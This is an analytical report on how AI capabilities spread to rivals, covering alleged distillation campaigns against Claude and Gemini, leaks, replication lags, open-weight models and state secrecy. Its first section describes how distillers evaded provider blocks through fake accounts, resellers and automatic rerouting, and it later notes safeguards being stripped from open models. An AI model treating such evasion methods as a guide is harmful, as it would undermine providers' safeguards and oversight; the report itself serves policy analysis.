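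American companies say that others are distilling their models on a large scale, which means training new models on their models' outputs. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of generating over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed more than 13 million of these exchanges to MiniMax and only about 150,000 to DeepSeek. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within a day. The same month, Google reported a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts meant to draw out the reasoning of its Gemini models.

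In June Anthropic accused operators linked to Alibaba of extracting about 28 million Claude responses (Ofonagoro, 2026, *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses*). It later attributed more than 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba, with a peak of nearly 3 million a day (The Jerusalem Post, *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models*). The two figures may overlap, and nobody outside Alibaba knows how many of the exchanges were used to train a model.

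On 8 September, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issued a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). They named the same four companies plus StepFun and Z.AI, and judged that the Chinese government probably knew about the campaigns. According to the agencies, the companies used resellers known as "transfer stations" to hide, shared premium subscriptions among teams of developers, and switched automatically to another route when a provider blocked one.

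The agencies also made the stronger claim that distillation is "the core, not merely a supplement" of how these companies develop AI. They called DeepSeek's widely quoted training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of distilled data. Stan (2026), in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, notes that this figure had helped convince markets that a frontier model could be cheap.

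This claim calls for caution. The agencies list twelve American models that they say DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. One of them, Claude Sonnet 4.5, came out on 29 September 2025, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models. That is after the period the agencies give, and eight months after DeepSeek first released R1. The list may include data for later updates, but the agencies do not explain the discrepancy. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) also cautions that the published figures do not measure how much Chinese AI as a whole owes to distillation.

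Moonshot's case gives a better idea of what distillation could contribute. The agencies believe Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train its Kimi K3 model. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 and Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July. If the agencies are right, Moonshot collected the data and trained on it in about five weeks. That is too little time to pretrain and finish a large model, so Moonshot most likely used the data in the last stages of training, on a model it had already built with its own chips and staff.

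The accused companies have said little. Alibaba had not replied to the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, when it published *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026). The article instead quoted Tian Feng, a former research director at the Chinese company SenseTime, who called distillation a common technique across the industry and the accusation an attempt to "kick away the ladder". Tian is right that the technique is common, and Anthropic agrees that developers routinely distil their own models, but that doesn't answer the charge of using fake accounts. DeepSeek addressed an earlier accusation during the peer review of its R1 paper, which *Nature* published in 2025. It told the reviewers that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning from OpenAI's models, though its underlying model was trained on web pages that may have included their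 output.

The agencies advised companies to watch for suspicious patterns of use, share their findings with one another, and subtly alter the answers they give to suspected distillers. Altering answers could hurt honest customers, since a business running millions of automated requests can look much like a distiller. OpenAI had already begun hiding its models' raw reasoning in 2024. To go further, a developer would have to show customers less or serve fewer of them. A state project that never released its model would close this channel altogether.

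### Theft and leaks

Most documented cases apart from Ding's are modest. In early 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and took details from employees' discussions about the design of its technology, but did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models. Executives told staff in April 2023. They did not tell the public or the FBI, because they believed the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government. The New York Times revealed the breach in July 2024.

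Weights have leaked too. In early 2023 Meta offered its LLaMA models to researchers who applied for access, and within about a week someone had posted the weights for anyone to download. In January 2024 an employee at a customer of Mistral, a French company, leaked a compressed copy of one of Mistral's models. Both companies had given the files to outsiders, so these leaks are weak evidence of how hard it would be to take weights that a company keeps on its own machines. In March 2026 Anthropic accidentally published the source code of its programming tool, Claude Code, in a routine update, and blamed human error.

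None of these incidents involved a foreign intelligence service copying the weights of a leading American model. Aschenbrenner and others think such a theft would be easy, and they may be right. A company might never notice a careful theft, and OpenAI's silence about the 2023 break-in suggests that the public might not hear about one that the company did notice.

### Which channels matter most

Publication has spread more AI knowledge than any other channel. The whole field learned about the transformer and most later training methods this way, and most of DeepSeek's home-grown staff could learn the subject from published work. Publication is probably still the main channel for rivals in other countries, because Chinese developers and universities keep publishing regardless of what American companies do.

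The methods that American companies no longer publish probably spread mainly through employees who change jobs, at least between companies in California. Employees can take both ideas and skill with them, the law protects their right to move, and they move often. The evidence is indirect, since SignalFire counted departures and nobody can count what those employees passed on.

Product access is the next most important channel. The alleged distillation campaigns are large, and the DeepSeek experiment shows that training on a good model's answers can greatly improve another model. A company doesn't learn how to pretrain a frontier model this way, and the model it trains on the answers must already be quite capable. But for a Chinese company that cannot easily hire OpenAI's staff, product access may well matter more than hiring.

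Theft ranks last based on the documented cases, but this is the least certain part of the ranking. A thief who copied a current model's weights would gain more in one night than someone distilling the model gains in months. The public record also probably misses the most successful thefts, much as Army security officers missed Fuchs and Hall while they worked at Los Alamos.

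## How quickly do rivals match a frontier AI result?

Replication lag is the time between one developer first demonstrating a capability and a rival matching it. Recent estimates of how far Chinese or open-weight models lag behind the American frontier range from a couple of weeks to ten months. Much of that variation comes from disagreement about what counts as a match.

When Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, the model scored above OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which had come out 84 days earlier, on an index run by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, according to Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*. A week later, two government testing bodies, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), published a weaker result for Kimi K3 in their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*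 (2026). They asked models to turn 41 known flaws in part of the Chrome browser into working attacks. The strongest US models took full control of the target in 20 cases on average, while Kimi K3 did so in none.

### What counts as a match

The narrowest measure of whether a rival has matched a result is its score on one benchmark, a fixed set of problems. Such a match is easy to date, but a benchmark stops distinguishing good models once they all solve most of it. In April, CAISI (2026) examined DeepSeek's V4 Pro, which correctly answered 90 per cent of a set of difficult science questions, compared with 96 per cent for GPT-5.5. On a private test that CAISI built, which involves rewriting programs in another programming language, V4 Pro scored 44 per cent and GPT-5.5 scored 78.

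The percentages in news reports have the same weakness. The Next Web's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* takes its figure for June 2026 from Bloomberg Intelligence. By October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the gap at around 3 per cent. Neither figure converts into months, and both could shrink on an ageing test even if the real gap stayed the same.

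A general index combines many benchmarks, so no single one decides the result, though it can hide a serious weakness in one area.

A follower can be months behind on ability and still be the first to offer an older ability cheaply. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a January 2025 finding that DeepSeek's R1 rivalled OpenAI's o1 at a thirtieth of the cost, and an August 2025 finding that models small enough to run on a home computer's graphics chip match the frontier within a year. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, one long simulated attack cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and an estimated $1.19 with V4 Pro, although V4 Pro did not get as far.

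Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, focus more on whether a model can do paid work. They write that "no one actually used R1" for anything economically valuable, whereas Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, can do many of the programming tasks that earn Anthropic its revenue. "No one" is surely an exaggeration, but if they are broadly right, Chinese models became real substitutes about eighteen months after R1's celebrated match in January 2025.

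### An early case: GPT-3

*Understanding the Diffusion of Large Language Models* (Cottier, 2022) traces when other developers built models similar to GPT-3, which OpenAI described in May 2020. DeepMind finished training a comparable model, Gopher, about seven months later, in December 2020, but did not announce it until December 2021. Researchers could not download a model of the same kind and size until Meta offered them OPT-175B in May 2022, almost two years after GPT-3.

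OpenAI had published GPT-3's design and most of its training method, so secrecy explains little of these lags. Rivals needed the time to assemble the chips and the people. Cottier thought the main obstacles for other developers were the cost of computing power and the shortage of engineers who could manage such large training runs.

### How the measurements work

Epoch AI estimates that the best open-weight models lagged the best closed models by an average of four months between 1 January and 28 May 2026. It compared them using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one score. For each day, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model so far and found the last date on which the best closed model was not clearly better. It re-estimated the scores many times from random resamples of the test results, and counted an open model as level if it scored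 higher in at least 5 per cent of the rounds. The lag rose to six months when the open model's best-estimate score had to be higher than the closed model's. Epoch AI's previous estimate, for January 2023 to October 2025, was three months.

Using a similar method, Epoch AI found that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023. The gap ranged from four to fourteen months. It was longest for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. No Chinese model surpassed it until May 2024.

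These figures measure how far a follower is behind the frontier, which can differ from the age of the model it has just matched. On Epoch AI's index, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 when it came out on 20 April 2026, slightly above the 150 of GPT-5, which was then 256 days old. But the frontier had hardly moved until Google released Gemini 3 Pro on 18 November 2025, so Kimi K2.6 was only 153 days behind. A government that wanted to know how long Chinese developers lacked GPT-5's abilities would need the 256-day figure. Both figures are approximate because the scores are uncertain by several points.

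CAISI borrows its method from school examinations. It treats models as students and tasks as exam questions, then estimates an ability θ for each model and a difficulty δ for each task. The chance that a model solves a task is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

so a model has an even chance when its ability equals the task's difficulty. On CAISI's scale GPT-5.5 scored 1260 and V4 Pro scored 800, which gives GPT-5.5 roughly fourteen times the odds of solving any given task. CAISI concluded that V4 Pro was about eight months behind, level with GPT-5. On the benchmarks that DeepSeek chose for its own report, the same model looked level with American models only two months old.

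CAISI committed to its benchmarks before it saw the results, and it reproduced one of DeepSeek's own scores to check that it was running the model properly. These precautions matter because CAISI belongs to a government that restricts chip sales to China, so a sceptic might suspect it of choosing harsh tests.

Tuning to benchmarks is a likelier explanation for much of the difference. Developers can train a model on problems that closely resemble a public test, which raises its score faster than its ability. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis posted on LessWrong, found that open models were four to six months behind on nine public benchmarks and eight to ten months behind on eight private ones. The private tests may also cover different skills, so tuning need not account for the whole difference. Epoch AI thinks its own four-month estimate may be too low because of tuning.

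### Are Chinese models 90 days behind?

In December 2026 Reuters quoted an unnamed source who was unhappy that American companies had paused their AI research on cryptography. The source said some estimates put China's models only 90 days behind. Geo News carried the report as *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), which does not identify the estimates.

The closest published figure appeared four days earlier in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), which measured how long open-weight models took to reach earlier frontier scores. It put Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo, an American open-weight model, 177 days behind. Other reports used different measures. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) used the Artificial Analysis index, CAISI (2026) applied its own mix of tests to Z.ai's GLM-5.2, and Mozilla's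 *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) used the length of the tasks models can complete.

| Source | Model | Yardstick | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| yaroslavvb, June | GLM-5.2 | Artificial Analysis index | 3.4 months |
| CAISI, July | GLM-5.2 | CAISI's general tests | about 6 months |
| AISI, July | GLM-5.2 | hacking tasks | 4 to 7 months |
| Mozilla, September | open-weight models | length of task | 4.4 months |
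| Epoch AI, October | GLM-5.3 | hacking index | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, December | Kimi K3.1 Pro | earlier frontier scores | 93 days |

Ninety days is therefore a fair estimate of how far the best Chinese model trails the frontier on general benchmarks around the time of its release. It is probably too short for the code-breaking research that Reuters's source was discussing, since code-breaking is more like hacking, where the measured lags are longer.

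Some people think the gap is shorter than 90 days. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, wrote after Kimi K3's release that China had caught up, and a Flanders-China headline put the gap at a couple of weeks. Some evidence supported this. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 counted that Kimi K3 beat Anthropic's newer Claude Fable 5 on 12 of the 35 benchmarks Moonshot published. But Moonshot chose those benchmarks, and its model did much worse on the government testers' hacking tasks.

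A lag that stays the same in months can also hide a growing difference in ability. Mozilla's analysts used data from the evaluator METR on how long a task, measured by the time a skilled person would need, a model can finish half the time. For closed models that length doubles about every 5.5 months. A lag of 4.4 months therefore means that closed models can handle tasks

2^(4.4 / 5.5) ≈ 1.74

times as long. If the doubling time halved, the same lag would mean tasks about three times as long. Mozilla found open models doubling faster than closed ones, every 3.9 months, which would narrow the gap if it continued.

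### From o1-preview to DeepSeek-R1

OpenAI released o1-preview on 12 September 2024. Its announcement, *Learning to Reason with LLMs*, explained that OpenAI had used reinforcement learning to teach the model to work through a problem step by step before answering. Results improved with more of this training and when the model spent longer on a question. OpenAI published a few complete examples of the reasoning and hid the rest. It did not reveal which problems it had trained the model on, how it rewarded good reasoning or how it kept the training stable.

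After OpenAI released o1-preview, rivals knew which line of research to pursue. On 20 November, 69 days after that release, DeepSeek released a public preview of a reasoning model that scored above o1-preview on a mathematics competition. Alibaba released an open-weight reasoning model on 28 November. DeepSeek published the full R1 on 20 January 2025, 130 days after o1-preview but only 46 days after OpenAI released the finished o1. R1 solved 79.8 per cent of the competition problems and o1 solved 79.2 per cent. The lag is therefore 46, 69 or 130 days, depending on which models one compares.

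Outsiders had guessed that OpenAI used a second model to grade every step of the reasoning, or searched through many possible continuations as a chess program does. DeepSeek tried both and described in the R1 paper why they had not worked well. The method that worked was simpler. DeepSeek gave its V3 model mathematics and programming problems with checkable answers and rewarded it mainly for getting them right. It already had a suitable algorithm, which it had published in February 2024, seven months before o1-preview. For each problem the model writes a group of answers, and the software compares each answer's reward r with the rest of the group:

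advantage = (r − group mean) / group standard deviation

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. In an experimental version called R1-Zero, this training alone raised the share of competition problems solved from 15.6 to 71 per cent. R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and switched between languages, so DeepSeek added several thousand worked examples and further rounds of training to produce R1.

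This looks like independent rediscovery of at least the central idea, though nobody outside OpenAI can check how similar the two methods are. The best evidence is R1-Zero, because DeepSeek gave that version no worked examples of reasoning to imitate. American agencies maintain that DeepSeek also distilled OpenAI's models, which DeepSeek denies. Within days after DeepSeek published its method, Jiayi Pan, a graduate student at Berkeley, and several colleagues reproduced the basic effect in a small model that solved number puzzles, for about $30.

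The 130 days do not include the time OpenAI worked on the method before showing it. In November 2023, Reuters reported that some OpenAI staff were excited about a project called Q*, which could solve school-level mathematics problems. In July 2024, it reported that the company had renamed the project Strawberry. If that project led to o1, OpenAI kept its method from rivals for at least fourteen months. For most of that time, rivals did not know how well the method would work.

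### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic gave only about 40 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic expected another company to need six to eighteen months to release a model with similar abilities. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reported that in AISI's tests, Mythos completed "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, in three of ten attempts. GPT-5.5 did so in two of ten. No earlier model had completed it, and with so few attempts, the difference could easily be chance.

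OpenAI and Anthropic reached about the same level of capability separately. OpenAI could not have copied Mythos in under a month, and it had been building GPT-5.5 for much longer than that. Anthropic's decision to restrict Mythos therefore had no effect on OpenAI. Sceptics of Anthropic's warnings pointed out that GPT-5.5 was also on a par with Mythos on a range of other hacking benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026).

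Open-weight models took longer, and the delay depends on the task. SecureWorld's *Alert* describes a test in which GLM-5.2, released on 16 June, roughly matched Mythos at spotting a common website flaw that lets users open other people's records. But GLM-5.2 scored only about 39 per cent, and spotting a flaw is usually easier than exploiting it. The Chinese security firm 360 claimed in June that its system had reached Mythos's level, but Baptista and Chen note that nobody had independently verified this.

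Kimi K3 completed The Last Ones once in ten attempts in July, about three months after Mythos. It reached step 17 on average, while the strongest American models reached step 28.5. By July, the best of them completed the attack in six or seven attempts out of ten. AISI and CAISI tested the American models with their safeguards off, so the comparison shows what the models can do rather than what customers can get them to do.

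GLM-5.3, which Z.ai released in the summer, came closer to practical use. Epoch AI reported in October that it had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the updates, at a cost of about $1,000 each. On Epoch AI's hacking index, however, GLM-5.3 only matched closed models from six or seven months earlier. Counting back from its release, that puts it at the level of early 2026, before Mythos. The public tests therefore do not clearly show that any open-weight model had matched Mythos Preview in all areas by mid-October, six months after its announcement. OpenAI caught up far sooner than Anthropic forecast, but the forecast may turn out about right for open-weight developers. Those developers also have newer models to match, since Anthropic had reached version 5.2 by 9 November (Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*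 (2026)).

Any ChatGPT subscriber could study o1-preview, but most of Anthropic's rivals could not use Mythos until June, when a version with safeguards went on general sale. The longer wait for an open-weight model to match Mythos fits the idea that restricting access slows followers down, but two cases can't establish it, especially as hacking and competition mathematics are very different tasks.

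### What shortens the lag

The o1 case shows how much rivals can learn from a demonstration. DeepSeek had the algorithm before September 2024, but it did not know that a large investment in this kind of training would be worthwhile until o1 was released that month.

Distillation helps most with abilities that a public product readily displays. American companies try to block requests for attack code, so a distiller can collect far fewer good examples of it than of ordinary programming. That may be why Kimi K3 did well on general tests but badly on exploits. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* also suggests distillation as an explanation.

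AI-assisted research has a less clear effect on the lag. A model that writes training software and runs experiments makes it easier to work out a method that someone else has only hinted at, and followers can use open-weight models for this or buy access to American ones. But the leading companies use their best models before anyone else can. Anthropic says that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 helped its engineers complete otherwise infeasible software migrations during testing, before the models were released. If each model speeds up work on the next, an early lead could grow. No one has yet measured which effect is larger.

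### Computing power

Chinese developers have far fewer chips than their American rivals. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that in 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing power as MiniMax and Zhipu (now Z.ai) combined. Followers can partly make up for this because they avoid some of the leader's dead ends and training methods improve every year. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5, which scored slightly below GPT-5, with about an eleventh of GPT-5's computation, though its figure for GPT-5 is speculative. But the final training run is only part of the computation needed, since a company that has to rediscover a secret method also needs chips for failed experiments.

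Until recently, Chinese companies could get around American export controls by renting advanced chips in data centres abroad. A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires a licence for chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. The Business Times reported that month, citing unnamed sources, that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses all access to rented chips abroad.

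By a rough calculation, that would lengthen the average lag. A follower is closest to the frontier on the day it releases a model, then slips behind until its next release. If it starts L months behind and releases every T months, its average lag is about L + T/2. For a company that starts three months behind, moving from a release every six months to one every twelve would raise the average from six months to nine. This matches the headline of Ahmed (2026), *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, which warns of a lag of up to nine months, though the match may be a coincidence. The calculation also assumes that no other Chinese company releases a better model in the meantime, and several might.

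A shortage of chips slows down a rival that already understands the method, as a shortage of uranium did in the 1940s. The shortage would matter even more if the method stayed secret, because the rival would also need chips to search for it.

### Models that outsiders have not seen

Nearly all these estimates compare publicly available models, and companies often have better ones they haven't released. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, seven months before releasing it. It announced o3 on 20 December 2024 and released it the following April, so it had already shown a stronger model when R1 matched o1 in January 2025. Epoch AI warns that its figures may understate the gap because leading companies hold back some of their most capable models for safety, commercial or competitive reasons.

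The measured lag can vary greatly depending on whether it is counted from a model's release or from the end of its training. A Chinese model surpassed GPT-4 14 months after GPT-4's release, but about 21 months after OpenAI finished training it. Chinese companies also have unreleased models, but a company trying to catch up has more reason to release early.

A state project might never release its models, so its lead would begin when it first had a capability. Foreign rivals would have no product to study and perhaps no proof that the capability was possible. The published lags of three to eight months may therefore understate the project's lead. But they would overstate it if a rival were already close to the same result on its own, as OpenAI was when Anthropic announced Mythos.

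## Do open-weight models make state secrecy pointless?

On 4 November 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot posted the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro for anyone to download. By Raschka's measure, the model was then level with Claude Fable 5.1, which had come out 64 days earlier. Even if a state project had owned Fable 5.1 and guarded its weights perfectly, the public might have had a model of similar general ability about two months later. Comparisons like this support an argument against state secrecy:

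1. Anyone can download the weights of capable models.
2. Nobody can recall weights once people have copied them.
3. These models trail the frontier by only months.
4. A state that keeps its best model secret therefore gains little.

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, came close to this argument in an open letter in July 2024. He wrote that closing American models would not keep them from China, because a model fits on a thumb drive and China is good at espionage. But he also wanted American companies to keep a lasting first-mover advantage. The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor went further in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They think the knowledge needed to build capable models has already spread too widely to contain, and that governments should instead prepare society to withstand misuse.

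### Who publishes weights, and how good they are

Chinese companies lead in open-weight models, chiefly Moonshot, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai. In August 2026, eight of the ten most used models on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many different models, had open weights, and seven of those eight were Chinese, according to Mozilla. American companies have become more active since then. Thinking Machines, Meta and Nvidia all drew attention with open models in the autumn, and Amazon released the weights of Ergo on 1 December. But most of the open models with more than 100 billion weights that Americans published between January and July were adapted from Chinese ones, as the financial news site 华尔街见闻 reported in *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”* (2026).

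More than 80 per cent of Chinese models with over 20 billion weights have licences that let companies modify and sell them, according to 钛媒体's *全球开源AI大洗牌，中国开源模型加速崛起* (2026).

The models' capabilities depend heavily on the task. The table compares percentage scores from the news site 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI* (2026) and a Korean summary of Moonshot's launch, *Kimi K3.1 Pro 출시* (2026).

| Task | Open-weight model | Closed model | Source |
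|---|---|---|---|
| Software engineering (DeepSWE) | GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3: 69 | Claude Fable 5: 70; best model: 74 | 凤凰网 |
| Work at a computer's command line (Terminal-Bench 4.0) | Kimi K3.1 Pro: 65.7 | Claude Opus 5.5: 66.4 | *Kimi K3.1 Pro 출시* |
| Very hard questions without tools (HLE-Diamond) | Kimi K3.1 Pro: 39.4 | commercial model: 65.8 | *Kimi K3.1 Pro 출시* |
| Rebuilding whole programs (ProgramBench) | Kimi K3.1 Pro: 31.5 | commercial model: 65.0 | *Kimi K3.1 Pro 출시* |
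| Scientific work (Terminal-Bench-Science) | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash: 13 | GPT-6 Astra: 63 | 凤凰网 |

DeepSeek's result was typical of open models in the science test, most of which scored below 10 per cent. In November, new tests by Artificial Analysis also suggested that Chinese open models may be weaker than previously estimated, according to VnExpress' *Mô hình AI mở của Trung Quốc có thể kém hơn ước tính* (2026). The claim that capable weights are public is therefore true of everyday programming but much less true of research. A government would presumably build a secret model for the harder tasks, where public models are weakest.

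### American companies and the House chairs

Models that can handle everyday tasks are good enough for many businesses. On 20 November 2026 the Republican chairs of two House committees, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, reported on the use of Chinese open models by American companies, including Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen on servers in the United States, and one assistant built this way handles about 80,000 conversations a day with guests and hosts, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). Neither Airbnb nor DoorDash had paid a Chinese developer.

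The chairs' report, published by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), compares the spread of open-weight models with that of Huawei's cheap network equipment, which Congress eventually had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove. The chairs expect models to be harder to remove, because someone can download a model once, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products without disclosing its origin.

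The chairs also describe a series of break-ins at large South Korean banks in late September and early October. According to public reports, the attacker used a Chinese hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. The chairs want American companies to stop relying on Chinese models, which is a different aim from keeping American research secret. But their evidence supports the first two steps of the argument, since the models are widely used and no government can withdraw them.

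### A release is permanent

A company that runs a model on its own servers can correct a fault, block a customer or switch the model off, but a developer that has published the weights can't do this for copies other people hold. Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, lists more than 170,000 models that people have built from Qwen. The House chairs report that a user can strip the safeguards from Z.ai's best open model with a few thousand dollars' worth of computing. Even if a published model turned out to contain nuclear secrets, the government could not use the born-secret rule to retrieve the copies.

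Legal restrictions can still discourage legitimate users from adopting open-weight models. The chairs would bar Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. Washington debated a wider ban in the summer and decided against it, according to Mozilla. Neither measure would stop a criminal or a foreign army that already has the files from using them.

Moonshot seems to have considered the danger. It removed hacking data from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training before publishing the weights, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*. The model's score on Moonshot's own test of writing attack code fell only from 90.5 to 81 per cent, and someone with suitable data could train some of the lost skill back in.

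However, a published model falls further behind the frontier as newer ones come out, so it soon matters little in a competition between governments. But an old model that can break into a hospital's unpatched software is still as dangerous to that hospital as it was when it was released.

A government that is unsure whether a model is harmless has a good reason to delay releasing the weights, because it can publish them later but nobody can undo a release. The delay may achieve little, however, if someone else publishes an equivalent model.

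### Is China closing its models?

The argument also depends on Chinese companies continuing to publish their best work. In July, Reuters reported that officials had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting foreign access to China's most advanced models, including open ones. One source said officials had discussed making any leak of proprietary AI technology a national security offence. *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026), the Straits Times' version of the story, also describes a proposal from a meeting of Chinese legal experts in May. Developers would only have to register basic open tools, officials would review more advanced ones, and the most sensitive models would stay unpublished or inside China.

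On 16 October China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. The draft covers running restricted models on servers abroad but not using them over the internet, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). That distinction makes sense if the government wants to keep control, because a Chinese company can cut off an online customer but cannot take back a copy of a model.

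So far the companies have kept publishing. Six days after the proposal, an account linked to state television announced that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered to release models openly and license them abroad (ChinaTechNews, *China won’t stop its AI from going global*, 2026). Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights less than two weeks later, and in late November the Communist Party's main newspaper praised the release (People's Daily, *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem*, 2026). However, some new licences require large commercial users to negotiate a separate agreement, so the models are becoming less free to use.

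If China did stop its companies from publishing their models, the best open model would probably be American. The best American one now, Amazon's Ergo, is about twice as far behind the frontier as Kimi K3.1 Pro, so the lag between open models and the frontier would roughly double at first. It could then grow further, because many American open models are built on Chinese ones. A US state project would benefit from the longer lag, but that benefit would depend on a decision by the Chinese government.

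### What the weights leave out

Someone who downloads a model learns its architecture, because the software needs that information to run it. The files do not show which data the developer used, in what order, or which experiments failed. Mozilla examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the training-data information that the standard definition of open-source AI requires. The developers of about half the leading models on Hugging Face do not disclose what hardware they used, according to the Chinese news site iFeng (凤凰网). A Swiss public consortium has released a model with its data and training code, but such full publication is rare among the strongest models.

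A state project could therefore keep its training method secret even while models of similar ability circulated. That secrecy would matter if the method led to better models later. But a rival can sometimes improve a model without knowing how it was originally trained. Moonshot made Kimi K3.1 Pro from the same base as Kimi K3, without a new pretraining run, mainly by adding a great deal of reinforcement learning. Anyone who has K3's weights and enough chips can attempt something similar.

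The chips needed to run a large open-weight model are an obstacle for some users. Kimi K3 has 2.78 trillion weights. At half a byte each, they take up about 1.4 terabytes, which fits on a pocket-sized drive but is several times the memory of a high-end AI chip. Mozilla found that the best model that runs on a single server scored ten points below the top score on a general index, and the best that runs on a single chip scored 23 points below it.

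Three days after presenting K3, Moonshot stopped accepting new subscribers because it lacked the computing power to serve them, as Krywko (2026) reported in *China’s Kimi K3 and the rise of open-weight AI models*. Publishing the weights let other companies, including some very large ones, run the model on their own machines. Fireworks, an American firm that hosts open models, processes more than 40 trillion text fragments a day, about twice what OpenAI's service for developers handled in late March, according to Cloutier and colleagues.

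Computing power matters most to someone who wants to run many copies of a model at once. A government with huge data centres could put thousands of copies to work on weapons research or improving AI, while a small group with the same weights could not. But a criminal who wants to break into one bank can rent as much computing power as the job needs.

### What if open models depend on closed ones?

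The House chairs believe much of China's apparent progress comes from distillation. In an April letter to Airbnb, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) had already accused Chinese laboratories of stealing American capabilities this way and releasing them as open weights.

If they are right, the short lag between open models and the frontier, which people cite as proof that secrecy is useless, exists partly because American companies sell access to their frontier models. A state project that never released its model would give distillers nothing to copy, and open models would fall further behind.

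The evidence is mixed. DeepSeek's experiments with R1 showed that a developer can find an important training method on its own. The chairs report that in September an unnamed American AI developer found that Z.ai's newest open model could build complete attacks about as well as Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced five months earlier. Few outsiders could have collected attack code from Mythos in that time, so Z.ai probably did not rely on copying it. But Epoch AI's hacking index puts Z.ai's GLM-5.3 at the level models had reached by early 2026, before Mythos, so the match may be less close than the chairs suggest.

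### What a few months can buy

Leopold Aschenbrenner, whose 2024 essays predicted a state project, makes the most ambitious case for secrecy. He expected AI systems to take over AI research and make years of progress in a much shorter time. A lead of a few months could then become a decisive military advantage. A large enough lead would also give the country ahead time to slow down and make its systems safe without being overtaken. He expected open models to fall behind once companies stopped publishing their best methods.

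Even without such a sudden acceleration, the difference in ability can grow while the lag in months stays constant. But the difference matters only if it lets the leader do something important that the follower can't. For example, if two models can both break into a bank, they are equally dangerous to the bank, even if one of them can also run a laboratory.

A modest lead can also help defenders, and a simple example shows how much. Suppose a state project discovers that its model can break into a certain kind of system, and it warns the owners at once. They repair the systems at a steady rate and finish in six months. Let D be the repair time and L the lag before an open-weight model can do the same. On the day the open model appears, the share of systems still unrepaired is

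1 − L/D

The total danger depends on how many systems remain open to attack and for how long. Compared with having no warning at all, it is

(1 − L/D)²

| Lag before an open model matches | Systems unrepaired on that day | Further months until repairs finish | Total exposure compared with no lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | all | 6 | 100% |
| 3 months | half | 3 | 25% |
| 5 months | one sixth | 1 | 3% |
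| 12 months | none | 0 | 0% |

If repairs take six months, a twelve-month lag before the open model arrives removes the danger completely, and a three-month lag removes three quarters of it. The early months help most because each system repaired by then is safe for the whole period that follows.

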